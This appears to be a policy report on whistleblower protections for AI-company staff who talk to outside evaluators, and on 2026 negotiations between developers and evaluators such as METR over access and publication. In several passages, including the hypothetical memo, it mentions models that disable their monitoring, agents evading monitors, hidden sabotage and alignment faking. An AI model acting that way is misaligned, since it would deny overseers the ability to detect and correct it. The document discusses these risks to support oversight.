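- **What they report:** information that gives reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken SB 53's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a "catastrophic risk".
- **Who receives it:** the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

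A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A researcher worried that a new design makes models harder to monitor might struggle to meet this test, because the loss of oversight is gradual and the researcher might not be able to identify a specific danger until much later.

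The first condition also excludes many people, such as an engineer who trains models and may notice a problem but isn't responsible for assessing it. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Excluded employees keep their rights under the general law, which covers only breaches of law.

Staff may find it easier to report a breach of the transparency rules than to prove a catastrophic danger. A large developer breaks the rules if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. Any frontier developer breaks them if it makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban does not specify an audience, so a company that knowingly gave an evaluator a false answer about such a risk might break the law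 even if it never repeated the answer in public.

As a result, the law would protect a safety employee who knew the answer was false if they told the Attorney General, but not if they told the evaluator relying on that answer.

SB 53's whistleblower section also leaves out some public bodies. It doesn't list California's Office of Emergency Services, which collects reports of AI incidents, including from members of the public, so an employee who went there would have to rely on the general law. The section's protection for disclosures to "a federal authority" could plausibly cover a message to the American government's testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but hardly the same message to the British AI Security Institute.

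Employees who qualify need to show only that a protected report probably contributed to their punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A court can intervene before the case ends and must consider the chilling effect on colleagues. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) welcomed the protection of internal reports and the requirement to tell staff about their rights.

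The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with her departure. She denied the discrimination. Under SB 53, a covered employee has to show that the report was one of the protected kinds, but does not have to disprove the company's explanation at the outset.

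The RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI, has no whistleblower rules. The state's general labour law protects reports to supervisors and public bodies, but again not to private evaluators.

### The immunity for trade secrets

An employee who discloses a secret also risks a lawsuit. In 2016, Congress added some immunity from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade-secret law. The text in govinfo's *Economic espionage* protects an individual who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". It also covers court filings under seal.

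Again, the list does not include private evaluators, but it allows disclosure to an official "either directly or indirectly". Suppose an employee gives an evaluator a sealed file to forward to the Attorney General. A lawyer could reasonably argue that the employee has indirectly disclosed the secret to an official. The argument is much weaker if the evaluator also uses the file for its own assessment, because reporting a violation is then no longer the only purpose. No court appears to have decided this question for an AI evaluator.

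The better-established route is through a lawyer. Grimes, in *Immunity Granted for First Time Under Defend Trade Secrets Act*, described the first court to grant the immunity, in the case of a dismissed manager who had disclosed company secrets to her attorney. An employee who isn't sure whether a concern amounts to a violation can show the evidence to a lawyer first, if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. The immunity doesn't cover someone who believes that a model is dangerous but that the company has broken no law.

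The immunity also does not protect staff from losing their jobs, and it covers only claims under trade-secret law. A company might still sue for breach of contract, though a court might refuse to enforce a contract that stopped someone from reporting a crime. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access to the material.

Criminal prosecution for talking to an evaluator seems unlikely. For the ordinary federal offence of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors must show that the person intended to economically benefit someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that the owner would be harmed. An employee trying to correct a safety assessment would rarely intend that economic benefit. Civil liability is easier to incur, because disclosing a secret in breach of a duty can be enough.

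### The complaint about OpenAI's contracts

Whistleblowers said in a 2024 complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any financial reward for reporting.

*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede communication with the Securities and Exchange Commission, whether or not an employee was prevented from reporting. A company can therefore break the rule with a contract that it never enforces. The rule also applies to privately held companies. In 2023 the Commission fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, over its separation agreements.

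The rule protects communication with one agency about possible breaches of securities law. An AI danger could be covered if, for example, a company had misled its investors about it. Even if the whistleblowers had won everything they sought, OpenAI's staff would have been no freer to speak to METR. But the rule is a useful precedent because it applies to the contract itself, whereas most whistleblower laws help only after an employee has spoken and suffered retaliation.

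### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. His office argued in its announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were deterring AI staff from reporting to the federal government.

The bill is still not law. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as pending on 5 November, after Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which fails if a single senator objects. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bills it has not passed will lapse. Supporters would then have to start again in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both houses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November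 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, expected that Congress to take a more active interest in AI companies.

The bill would cover more people than SB 53, including former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their jobs. They could report breaches of federal law, security weaknesses that might allow someone to steal advanced AI, or a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. A successful claimant could get reinstatement, legal costs and twice their lost pay. No contract could waive these rights.

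Gitau and colleagues support the bill but object to its wording about an appropriate response, because an employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had dealt with it badly, and the company could cite almost any measure in its defence. They also want the bill to mention company shares explicitly, because shares can make up about half of an engineer's pay at Anthropic and courts disagree about whether a dismissed employee can recover shares not yet earned.

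Staff could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or "another individual working for the employer" who they reasonably believe can investigate or address the misconduct. The last category might cover embedded evaluators. Anthropic pays Faculty for its work, so an employee might argue that Faculty's staff inside the company work for Anthropic and have authority to investigate. The argument would be harder to make for METR, which takes no payment. If courts accepted this reasoning, employees would be safer talking to the evaluator with closer commercial ties to the developer, which can't be what Congress intends.

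### European law

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Article 87 of the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act, with effect from August 2026. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so neglecting a danger may itself be a breach. American staff have more trouble getting protection when the danger they report is serious but legal.

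An employee may report inside the company or go directly to a public authority. In November 2025 the European AI Office opened a channel for reporting breaches of the AI Act. People can stay anonymous while answering the office's questions through a secure inbox. Employees of general-purpose AI companies can therefore approach a public body that, unlike California's Attorney General, specialises in AI.

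A private evaluator does not count as a public authority, but the directive lets companies hire outsiders to run their internal reporting channels, and its preamble lists auditors as one example. A developer could therefore appoint an evaluator to receive reports from staff, if the evaluator could guarantee independence and confidentiality. Employees who told the evaluator about a breach would then have a much better claim to protection. Inviting an evaluator only to test a model probably does not strengthen their claim in this way.

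European trade-secret law is also more flexible, because its exception for revealing wrongdoing or illegal activity in the public interest does not list permitted recipients. If a developer sued an employee for telling an evaluator about a breach, the employee could try to rely on this exception. It would help with the lawsuit but might not protect the employee's job, and it is unknown how courts would apply it to disclosures to an AI evaluator.

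The directive is applied through the laws of the 27 member states, which differ in detail. It is most useful to staff employed in Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but a European authority would have little power to reverse a dismissal in California.

### One memo, four recipients

Suppose an engineer at a large Californian developer assesses the risk of safety incidents. Tests suggest that an unreleased model disables its monitoring when it can. The company promised in its published framework to suspend internal use of such a model, but managers have kept using it. The engineer writes a memo about this and includes part of the model's architecture to explain why the monitor failed. The engineer sends the same memo to a manager, the Attorney General, an evaluator under contract and a journalist.

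The table shows whether each law would protect the engineer. An asterisk marks an answer that depends on an argument no court appears to have tested.

| | Manager | Attorney General | Evaluator | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trade-secret immunity** | Not needed if the manager may see the material | Yes, if in confidence and solely to report a suspected violation | No, except perhaps as a route to an official* | No |
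| **SB 53** | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| **General Californian law** | Yes, subject to the trade-secret exception* | Yes, subject to the same exception* | No | No |
| **SEC Rule 21F-17** | No | No; covers the SEC only | No | No |
| **Federal bill, if passed** | Yes, if the danger or a federal breach qualifies | Yes, on the same condition | No, except perhaps an embedded evaluator working for the developer* | No |
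| **EU rules, for staff in Europe** | Yes, most safely through the internal channel | Yes, for the equivalent European authority | Only if it runs the company's channel* | Only in limited circumstances |

Telling the manager keeps the secret inside the company, and SB 53 protects the report because the developer has apparently broken its own framework. But the manager may have helped decide to keep using the model. The anonymous channel might be better, since reports there normally reach the directors.

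The Attorney General is the safest outside recipient for the engineer's report, because SB 53 protects the engineer's job and the federal immunity covers the passage on architecture. However, the report may not help the evaluator. The Attorney General may share it with other parts of government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security, but the state's records law gives the public no right to see it.

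If the engineer shares the memo with the **evaluator**, legal protection depends mainly on the developer's permission. If the company has told staff to discuss monitoring failures with the evaluator, most of the memo may be an authorised disclosure. The passage on architecture may not be; Anthropic's rules for METR, for example, exclude that subject. The evaluator's promise of confidentiality reduces the likely damage but does not give the engineer permission.

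Under every American law in the table, staff take the greatest risk when they disclose information to a journalist. The European directive can protect a public disclosure if earlier reports did not lead to adequate action in time, or if the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger. Gitau and colleagues want the American bill to include a similar provision, though they acknowledge that protecting direct disclosure to the public would be unprecedented in the United States.

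Sending all four copies also weakens the engineer's position on the two protected copies. Suppose the memo reaches the Attorney General on Monday and the evaluator on Tuesday, and the company dismisses the engineer on Friday. If the engineer argues that Monday's report contributed to the decision, the company can reply that it would have dismissed anyone who sent architecture details to an outsider without permission. It would have to prove this to a high standard, but SB 53 doesn't prohibit dismissing the engineer for Tuesday's message.

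### The evaluator's own duties

The evaluator has its own contract with the developer, and the engineer is not a party to it. If METR receives the memo, its NDA probably restricts what it can do with the contents, even though it didn't ask for them. Some agreements might also require it to tell the developer about information it received by mistake, which could expose the engineer. Evaluators should settle what their agreements require before they interview employees, and tell them.

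An evaluator can also face legal risk if it accepts a secret that it knows the employee had no right to share. The safest response may be to stop reading and consult a lawyer. The trade-secret immunity protects any "individual", so a METR researcher who saw evidence of a crime could report it in confidence to an official or a lawyer. The immunity would not allow METR to put the evidence in a public report.

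The researcher would have little protection if the developer then retaliated. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluators' staff usually work for a separate organisation and so fall outside the federal bill's definition of a covered individual in relation to the developer. They propose protecting anyone to whom a developer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They cite as precedent the Supreme Court's 2014 decision in *Lawson v. FMR*, which held that employees of a public company's contractors are also protected from retaliation for reporting corporate fraud.

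The precedent only partly fits, because the employees in *Lawson* were suing their own employers. A developer cannot dismiss METR's staff, but it can end METR's access or decline to invite it back. Gitau and colleagues try to address this by extending protection to organisations and applying the ban on retaliation to any entity that can influence an evaluator's work through a contract. A developer could still say it preferred another evaluator, and a court would find that hard to disprove.

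Their proposal would protect evaluators who report to the government, but not a developer's employees who report to evaluators. The engineer would still be taking a risk even if Congress passed it in full.

### Whether evaluators should be protected recipients

Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the lists, mainly for their expertise. An evaluator that has already read a model's transcripts can judge quickly whether a failed monitor is a serious problem, while an attorney general's office would probably have to hire someone to explain it. An early correction could also prevent a misleading report from being published. Employees who have doubts but no accusation to make may be more willing to talk to a researcher than to a law-enforcement agency.

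The case for protecting employees is particularly strong when they want to correct something false that the company has told the evaluator. The company chose to submit its claims to outside scrutiny, so it can't reasonably object if the evaluator learns they are wrong. In finance, American securities rules already forbid officers and directors of public companies from misleading or coercing the companies' auditors.

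Developers can answer that sharing information with a public official is very different from sharing it with a private researcher. Federal officials can go to prison for disclosing trade secrets they learn at work. Evaluators may join a rival or, as METR did in 2026, accidentally expose sensitive data. An official can also order an investigation, while an evaluator can often only ask the developer for an explanation.

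A broad rule might also reduce evaluators' access. While evaluations remain voluntary, a developer that fears losing control of what staff disclose can invite fewer evaluators, keep them away from employees or choose ones that ask less. This is currently the best argument against the change, but it would be much weaker if the law required audits, as Illinois law will from 2028.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would make the Commerce Department responsible for accreditation. The department would license and oversee "independent verification organizations", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI supports the bill's audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. A licence could require secure storage and strict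 confidentiality, and the government could withdraw it from an organisation that leaked information.

The bill could also affect California's existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the wider package would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules. It is unclear whether this would include SB 53's whistleblower section, which is in the state's Labor Code. Lau and colleagues reported that by December Trahan was reworking the bill to override only less strict state AI laws.

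A narrow protection seems better than adding evaluators to every list of people to whom staff may legally disclose information. It could cover truthful answers to an accredited evaluator's questions and corrections of false information, as long as the evaluator had a legal duty of confidentiality. Employees would still need permission to volunteer design secrets that the evaluator did not need. An evaluator that found signs of a crime or a catastrophic danger could report them to a regulator. There would still be some disputes over which secrets an answer required, but employees would no longer have to risk their jobs to avoid giving a misleading answer.

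Even without new legislation, a developer could promise its staff in writing that it will not punish good-faith answers to named evaluators, and say which subjects the promise excludes. Employees could then try to enforce the promise as a contract. The developer could also give the evaluator a right to pass serious concerns to a regulator. Until such protections are in place, an employee who is unsure can ask a lawyer or use a service such as Third Opinion, run by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative. It lets insiders put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information.

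## September and October 2026: bargaining over who may publish what

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised to give outsiders access to their companies in the same month that OpenAI investigated its own staff. Developers and evaluators then negotiated, mostly in private, over what those promises meant, and argued mainly about who would decide what an evaluator could publish.

### The September promises

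On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" that companies should slow the improvement of their models. Under his plan, competitors would need an exemption from American antitrust law before they could agree on limits, and democracies would have to negotiate with authoritarian governments. The only step Anthropic could take alone was the first, letting independent evaluators work inside the company.

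Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that Anthropic would give evaluators such as METR desks, entry badges, company computers and permissions similar to those of its own risk teams. Evaluators could speak directly to employees and publish their conclusions "without editorial control". Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding that was merely unfavourable. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent, whereas evaluators had usually worked on one model or report at a time.

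Anthropic had already published hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, focused on this sentence because it distinguishes a report's length from its completeness. Amodei's concession is also a good argument for limiting redactions, since a company that can remove whatever it likes from an evaluator's report is again choosing what to omit.

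Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would give evaluators access like that of employees. Within days OpenAI added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Reuters reported that OpenAI wanted developers and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, and developers could protect sensitive information.

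Both promises allowed redaction, which METR had long accepted, but did not specify who would decide whether a passage was sensitive, or whether an evaluator could tell readers that the developer had decided wrongly. OpenAI's wish to agree on scope in advance was also reasonable, but when it had done so for the Hugging Face investigation, it had excluded its own safeguards.

### The White House accord

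On 29 September President Trump and six executives, from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company would monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and make sure the models did not break into other systems. An internal team would check that these controls worked. An independent external auditor or evaluator would also assess them. An independent board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

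Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the agreement names no common auditor and no single testing method. Instead, the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves".

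The accord also left open what the public would see. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the signatories as writing that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology. But the evaluators' reports go to the board committee, and a company could apparently keep its promise without publishing any.

Still, the accord committed Google, Meta and xAI to some form of outside evaluation, which Amodei's essay could not do. The signatories also accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law. Evaluators had got these companies to accept outside evaluation in principle and could now argue with them about the terms.

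### The evaluators' letter

Evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September. By mid-October, more than 200 researchers had signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters listed three of the conditions: independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The evaluators also wanted those who work inside a developer to have no other significant business with it.

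An evaluator's control over its findings matters most when it and the developer disagree about what the evidence means. Broad access prevents a developer from granting that control but showing the evaluator very little. The condition on retaliation applies after the evaluator reports, when a developer that dislikes the report can end the evaluator's access even if it hasn't censored anything.

Protection from retaliation is the hardest condition to write into a contract, because a developer can decline to renew an agreement. A long fixed term would help, because the developer would have to break the contract to remove an evaluator early. A public explanation whenever an arrangement ends would also help.

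### What the companies asked for in private

On 13 October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

If the report is right, the companies asked for more control than they had accepted in the spring. METR's agreements for its Frontier Risk Report gave none of the four participating developers a right to approve the public version. But embedded evaluators would see much more than METR had, so a careless report could harm the companies more.

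Reuters had also seen an example of the contracts that developers already use with some evaluators. These can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in business and do not by themselves show that a company wants to rewrite conclusions. Their effect depends on how broadly the contract defines "confidential".

Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions, but it confirmed that it wanted publication approval in some cases. It said that in current talks with evaluators it had worked with before, it had made clear that they would control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the evaluators learned how its models operate and the two sides built a working relationship.

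OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether there had been major redactions. This is consistent with the two sources' account, since OpenAI described its current position and they described what it had wanted on 5 October. OpenAI could also have sought control over particular passages without asking to approve the whole text.

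Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, gave a named account of the same period. In a post quoted by thezvi, he wrote that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. He said he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni is in dispute with OpenAI, and he was describing access rather than publication, but his account supports the idea that Altman's public promise had not settled the terms being negotiated in private.

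It is unclear why Anthropic changed its position. Publicity from the Reuters story can't fully explain the change, because the talks had reportedly progressed five days before the story appeared. Amodei's essay gave evaluators a strong argument, since he had publicly promised what they were requesting in the private talks.

### Minders and rival companies

Reuters also reported two proposals for preventing leaks. Under one, employees would watch embedded evaluators at work. OpenAI had already tried something similar from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood tested its monitoring of agents. According to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, the two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. METR and Redwood still described their access as deep.

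An evaluator can therefore do useful technical work with an escort, especially when the work is mostly reading code. Escorts are a bigger problem in interviews, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals, because an employee might worry about being seen with the evaluator at all. A sensible compromise would be to escort evaluators in areas that hold the most valuable secrets and let them interview staff in private.

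The other proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Its effect depends heavily on whether it applies to individuals or whole organisations. A bar on individuals would resemble the separation between projects described in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026). If the bar covered organisations, METR would have to choose one developer, and the others would have to find another evaluator from the few groups that can do this work.

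The companies evidently did not impose the wider version on METR. It had six people inside Anthropic in October, and OpenAI still agreed to a METR assessment in November. Even a bar on individuals would require METR to have a separate team for each developer. Such a bar also can't prevent an evaluator from moving to a rival later, because that would require a waiting period between jobs.

### METR's conditions of 14 October

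METR published its own proposal on 14 October, the day after the Reuters story. It asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication of assessments, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV.

These conditions would address problems METR had encountered in earlier work. An evaluator can use private interviews to check a company's written answers. Timing matters because a warning about a model loses much of its value once the developer has replaced the model. Some delay is justified, for instance while a company fixes a flaw that attackers could exploit. But ten weeks passed between the end of the monitoring exercise at OpenAI and the public summary, and a developer can release a new model in less time.

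METR described three kinds of assessment in its recommendations on loss of control. In the first, it would analyse a developer's internal incidents and consider whether training might be suppressing evidence of worse misalignment. In the second, it would examine whether AI agents inside the company could do serious harm undetected. In the third, it would measure how much AI was speeding up the developer's research.

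Evaluators need different confidential information for each assessment. They have to see how the developer rewarded a model to find out whether training has taught it to hide bad behaviour. They need to know where the monitors are weak to judge whether an agent could escape notice. Measuring the speed of research may require figures on computing power and the results of unpublished experiments, which would be valuable to competitors.

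METR's ideal was for evaluators to have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones noted that this included training code and the company's simulation tools. With that access, evaluators can rerun an experiment with one thing changed instead of asking the developer to do it. They can also look for records that nobody thought to offer them, which the Hugging Face investigators could not do.

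### Six METR staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees already had company hardware, office space and access to internal tools broadly like that of its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reported that the company encouraged its own staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on the risk that models act against their developers' intentions.

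Anthropic excluded customer data, legally privileged information, and model architecture. CNA reported that only "certain" details of the architecture were excluded, while NDTV described the whole subject as off limits. The difference could matter if METR needs to ask about hidden computation.

METR may publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices. Anthropic cannot veto these assessments and can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had a veto over METR's reviews but never used it.

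Suppose METR concludes from an internal experiment that Anthropic's monitor misses a certain kind of sabotage. Anthropic might require METR to remove the details of the experiment because a thief or a misbehaving agent could exploit them. METR could still publish the conclusion and say that important evidence was missing and that it thought Anthropic had removed too much. Readers would then know about the dispute and could press Anthropic to explain itself.

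The weak point is how the categories are defined. CNA gave customer data, privileged information and certain architecture details as examples of what Anthropic could redact. If those were the only categories, redaction would rarely matter, since METR does not receive most of that material. But Anthropic also said publicly that information about computing power and training was commercially sensitive, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). As thezvi pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR noted in its first report under the arrangement that some of its key findings had been redacted, so the categories can evidently cover central evidence.

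METR's right to object publicly is valuable partly because it discourages Anthropic from misusing a category, but it doesn't give METR anyone to appeal to. A neutral person with access to the unredacted report, perhaps a lawyer or a retired judge, could decide whether a passage fell into the agreed category. That would make the word "narrow" easier to enforce, though both sides would have to trust that person with the redacted information.

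### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing.

| | First tier | Second tier | Third tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access** | What the evaluator needs for a narrow investigation | More non-public information | Similar to an employee's, with excluded categories |
| **Publication** | Anthropic must approve the report | No approval; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute it publicly | Similar to the second tier |
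| **Example** | SecureBio | None named in the October announcement | METR |

SecureBio, the non-profit that tests models for biological risks, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. It has already published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the new review.

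A new evaluator may not yet know which details are dangerous or commercially valuable, and publishing the wrong detail about biological weapons could help someone make one. That is a reason to start it on the first tier, but Anthropic could prevent such mistakes with a right to redact. A right to approve the whole report also lets Anthropic block criticism that contains no dangerous detail.

The prospect of promotion also creates a conflict of interest, because SecureBio must satisfy the company it is reviewing before it can publish without approval. Nothing suggests that SecureBio has softened its work or that Anthropic expects it to. Still, Anthropic could remove the doubt by setting out in advance what an evaluator must do to be promoted, such as completing a review without leaking anything.

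The first tier also fits poorly with Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators. Infobae reported that Anthropic expects evaluators of frontier models to have enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. The company also expects them to be financially and operationally independent, to have enough access, and to be free to publish without prior restrictions. An evaluator that needs Anthropic's approval to publish does not meet the last criterion.

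Faculty's commercial ties to Anthropic raise the question of whether it is financially independent. Anthropic wants Faculty to evaluate models, attack them to find weaknesses, and assess whether they behave as intended. When Anthropic named Faculty as an embedded evaluator in September, the two companies had not yet agreed on what Faculty could see or how it would report its findings.

Readers therefore can't reliably infer an evaluator's freedom from the word "embedded". Faculty's staff may work in the same building as METR's, but Anthropic said in October that its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. A consultancy can do excellent technical work on a client's models, but readers need to know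 the commercial ties and publication terms to judge how far to trust the work.

Anthropic was also in early talks with Hugging Face, which has experience of what rogue agents can do. But Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for much of the industry, so it would presumably have to disclose its business interests.

### What OpenAI and the others offered

OpenAI's stated position on findings and redactions was similar to Anthropic's, but its practice varied. For the monitoring exercise of July and August, METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a 61-page report. Under terms agreed before the September promises, they could publish only a broad summary and had no right to disclose redactions. The evaluators said they expected more openness next time.

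On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It said that, depending on the evaluation, assessors would receive some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and copies of models from different stages of training. OpenAI's offer could be more generous than Anthropic's in one respect, because source code might reveal some of the architecture that Anthropic withholds from METR.

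It offered less time and less access to staff. Apollo will have a team of six inside the company for four months. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, with broader access. thezvi pointed out that assessors have no access to Slack and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

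METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within that run. But it had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and a single run may not reveal problems that arise elsewhere.

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

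The rule helps catch errors when an employee misremembers an event or knows only part of it, and a formal confirmation makes the company responsible for the answer. But when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something, OpenAI learns what an employee has said. If only three people knew the fact, OpenAI could easily guess who shared it. OpenAI also selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, and the rule could discourage even them from speaking freely.

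OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord. They plausibly do, but they fall well short of the employee-like access Altman promised. OpenAI did invite the four evaluators voluntarily, and thezvi thought they were good choices. The three dismissed safety researchers saw the terms as a retreat and argued that the structure would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things.

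Google, Meta and xAI had offered less in public, and none of them appears to have announced an arrangement like METR's at Anthropic. METR lists Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies that have worked with it on pilot risk assessments, and both contributed confidential information to the Frontier Risk Report. xAI has given METR free access to its models. All three signed the accord, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, stressed the need for public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

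### Who chooses the evaluators

Developers usually choose who evaluates them, even when the evaluator has excellent publication terms. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI had picked its assessors, could in many cases approve individual members of their teams, and had given each organisation different terms. On this view, an assessment is not independent if the developer has a say in who conducts it and what they examine.

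The objection is strongest where an evaluator has a commercial reason to please the developer. Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire is said to have declined, which suggests some independence, but its project looks more like technical help than an inspection.

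METR is in a better position because it takes no payment for its assessments. It also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its reports, but it still needs developers to give it access. A developer can also choose an honest evaluator who happens to be interested in something other than the company's worst problem. The resulting report could miss that problem even if every sentence in it were true.

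Governments can also choose testers, but they have their own interests. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the British AI Security Institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). The Trump administration had been blocking American companies from giving the institute early access and lifted the block on 11 October, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. It is unclear whether the block explains Anthropic's refusal. Either way, the administration had temporarily kept American developers from using an evaluator with no commercial reason to please them.

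Mandatory audits will not automatically solve the problem. The Illinois law described by MINT Lab requires developers to commission independent audits from 2028, so developers will still hire their own auditors. Having the board committee required by the White House accord choose the evaluator would partly address this. At American public companies, a committee of independent directors already appoints the financial auditor. A regulator could go further and assign evaluators from an approved list, which would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one.

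### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei and Anthropic compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison explains why an evaluator might work on site for months. An examiner who attends meetings with staff can notice a problem that nobody would put in a report for outsiders, and ask about it before it becomes a crisis.

Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. A bank cannot refuse examination or choose friendlier examiners, and the examiners' agency can order it to correct unsafe practices. American law also lets a bank show examiners privileged documents without losing the privilege. Anthropic has no such protection when it deals with METR, which is a good reason both to exclude legal advice from what it shares and to change the law.

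METR has more freedom to publish than American bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are normally confidential. The public relies on the bank regulator to act on what examiners find, but METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. If METR finds a danger that the company refuses to address, its main recourse is to tell the public, so a redaction that would be tolerable in a bank examination could leave it with very little influence.

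"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell welcomed the access but pointed out that large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established practice. Employee-level access also gives the six evaluators as many documents as an employee can see, and they will leave many unread because they must also design their own tests.

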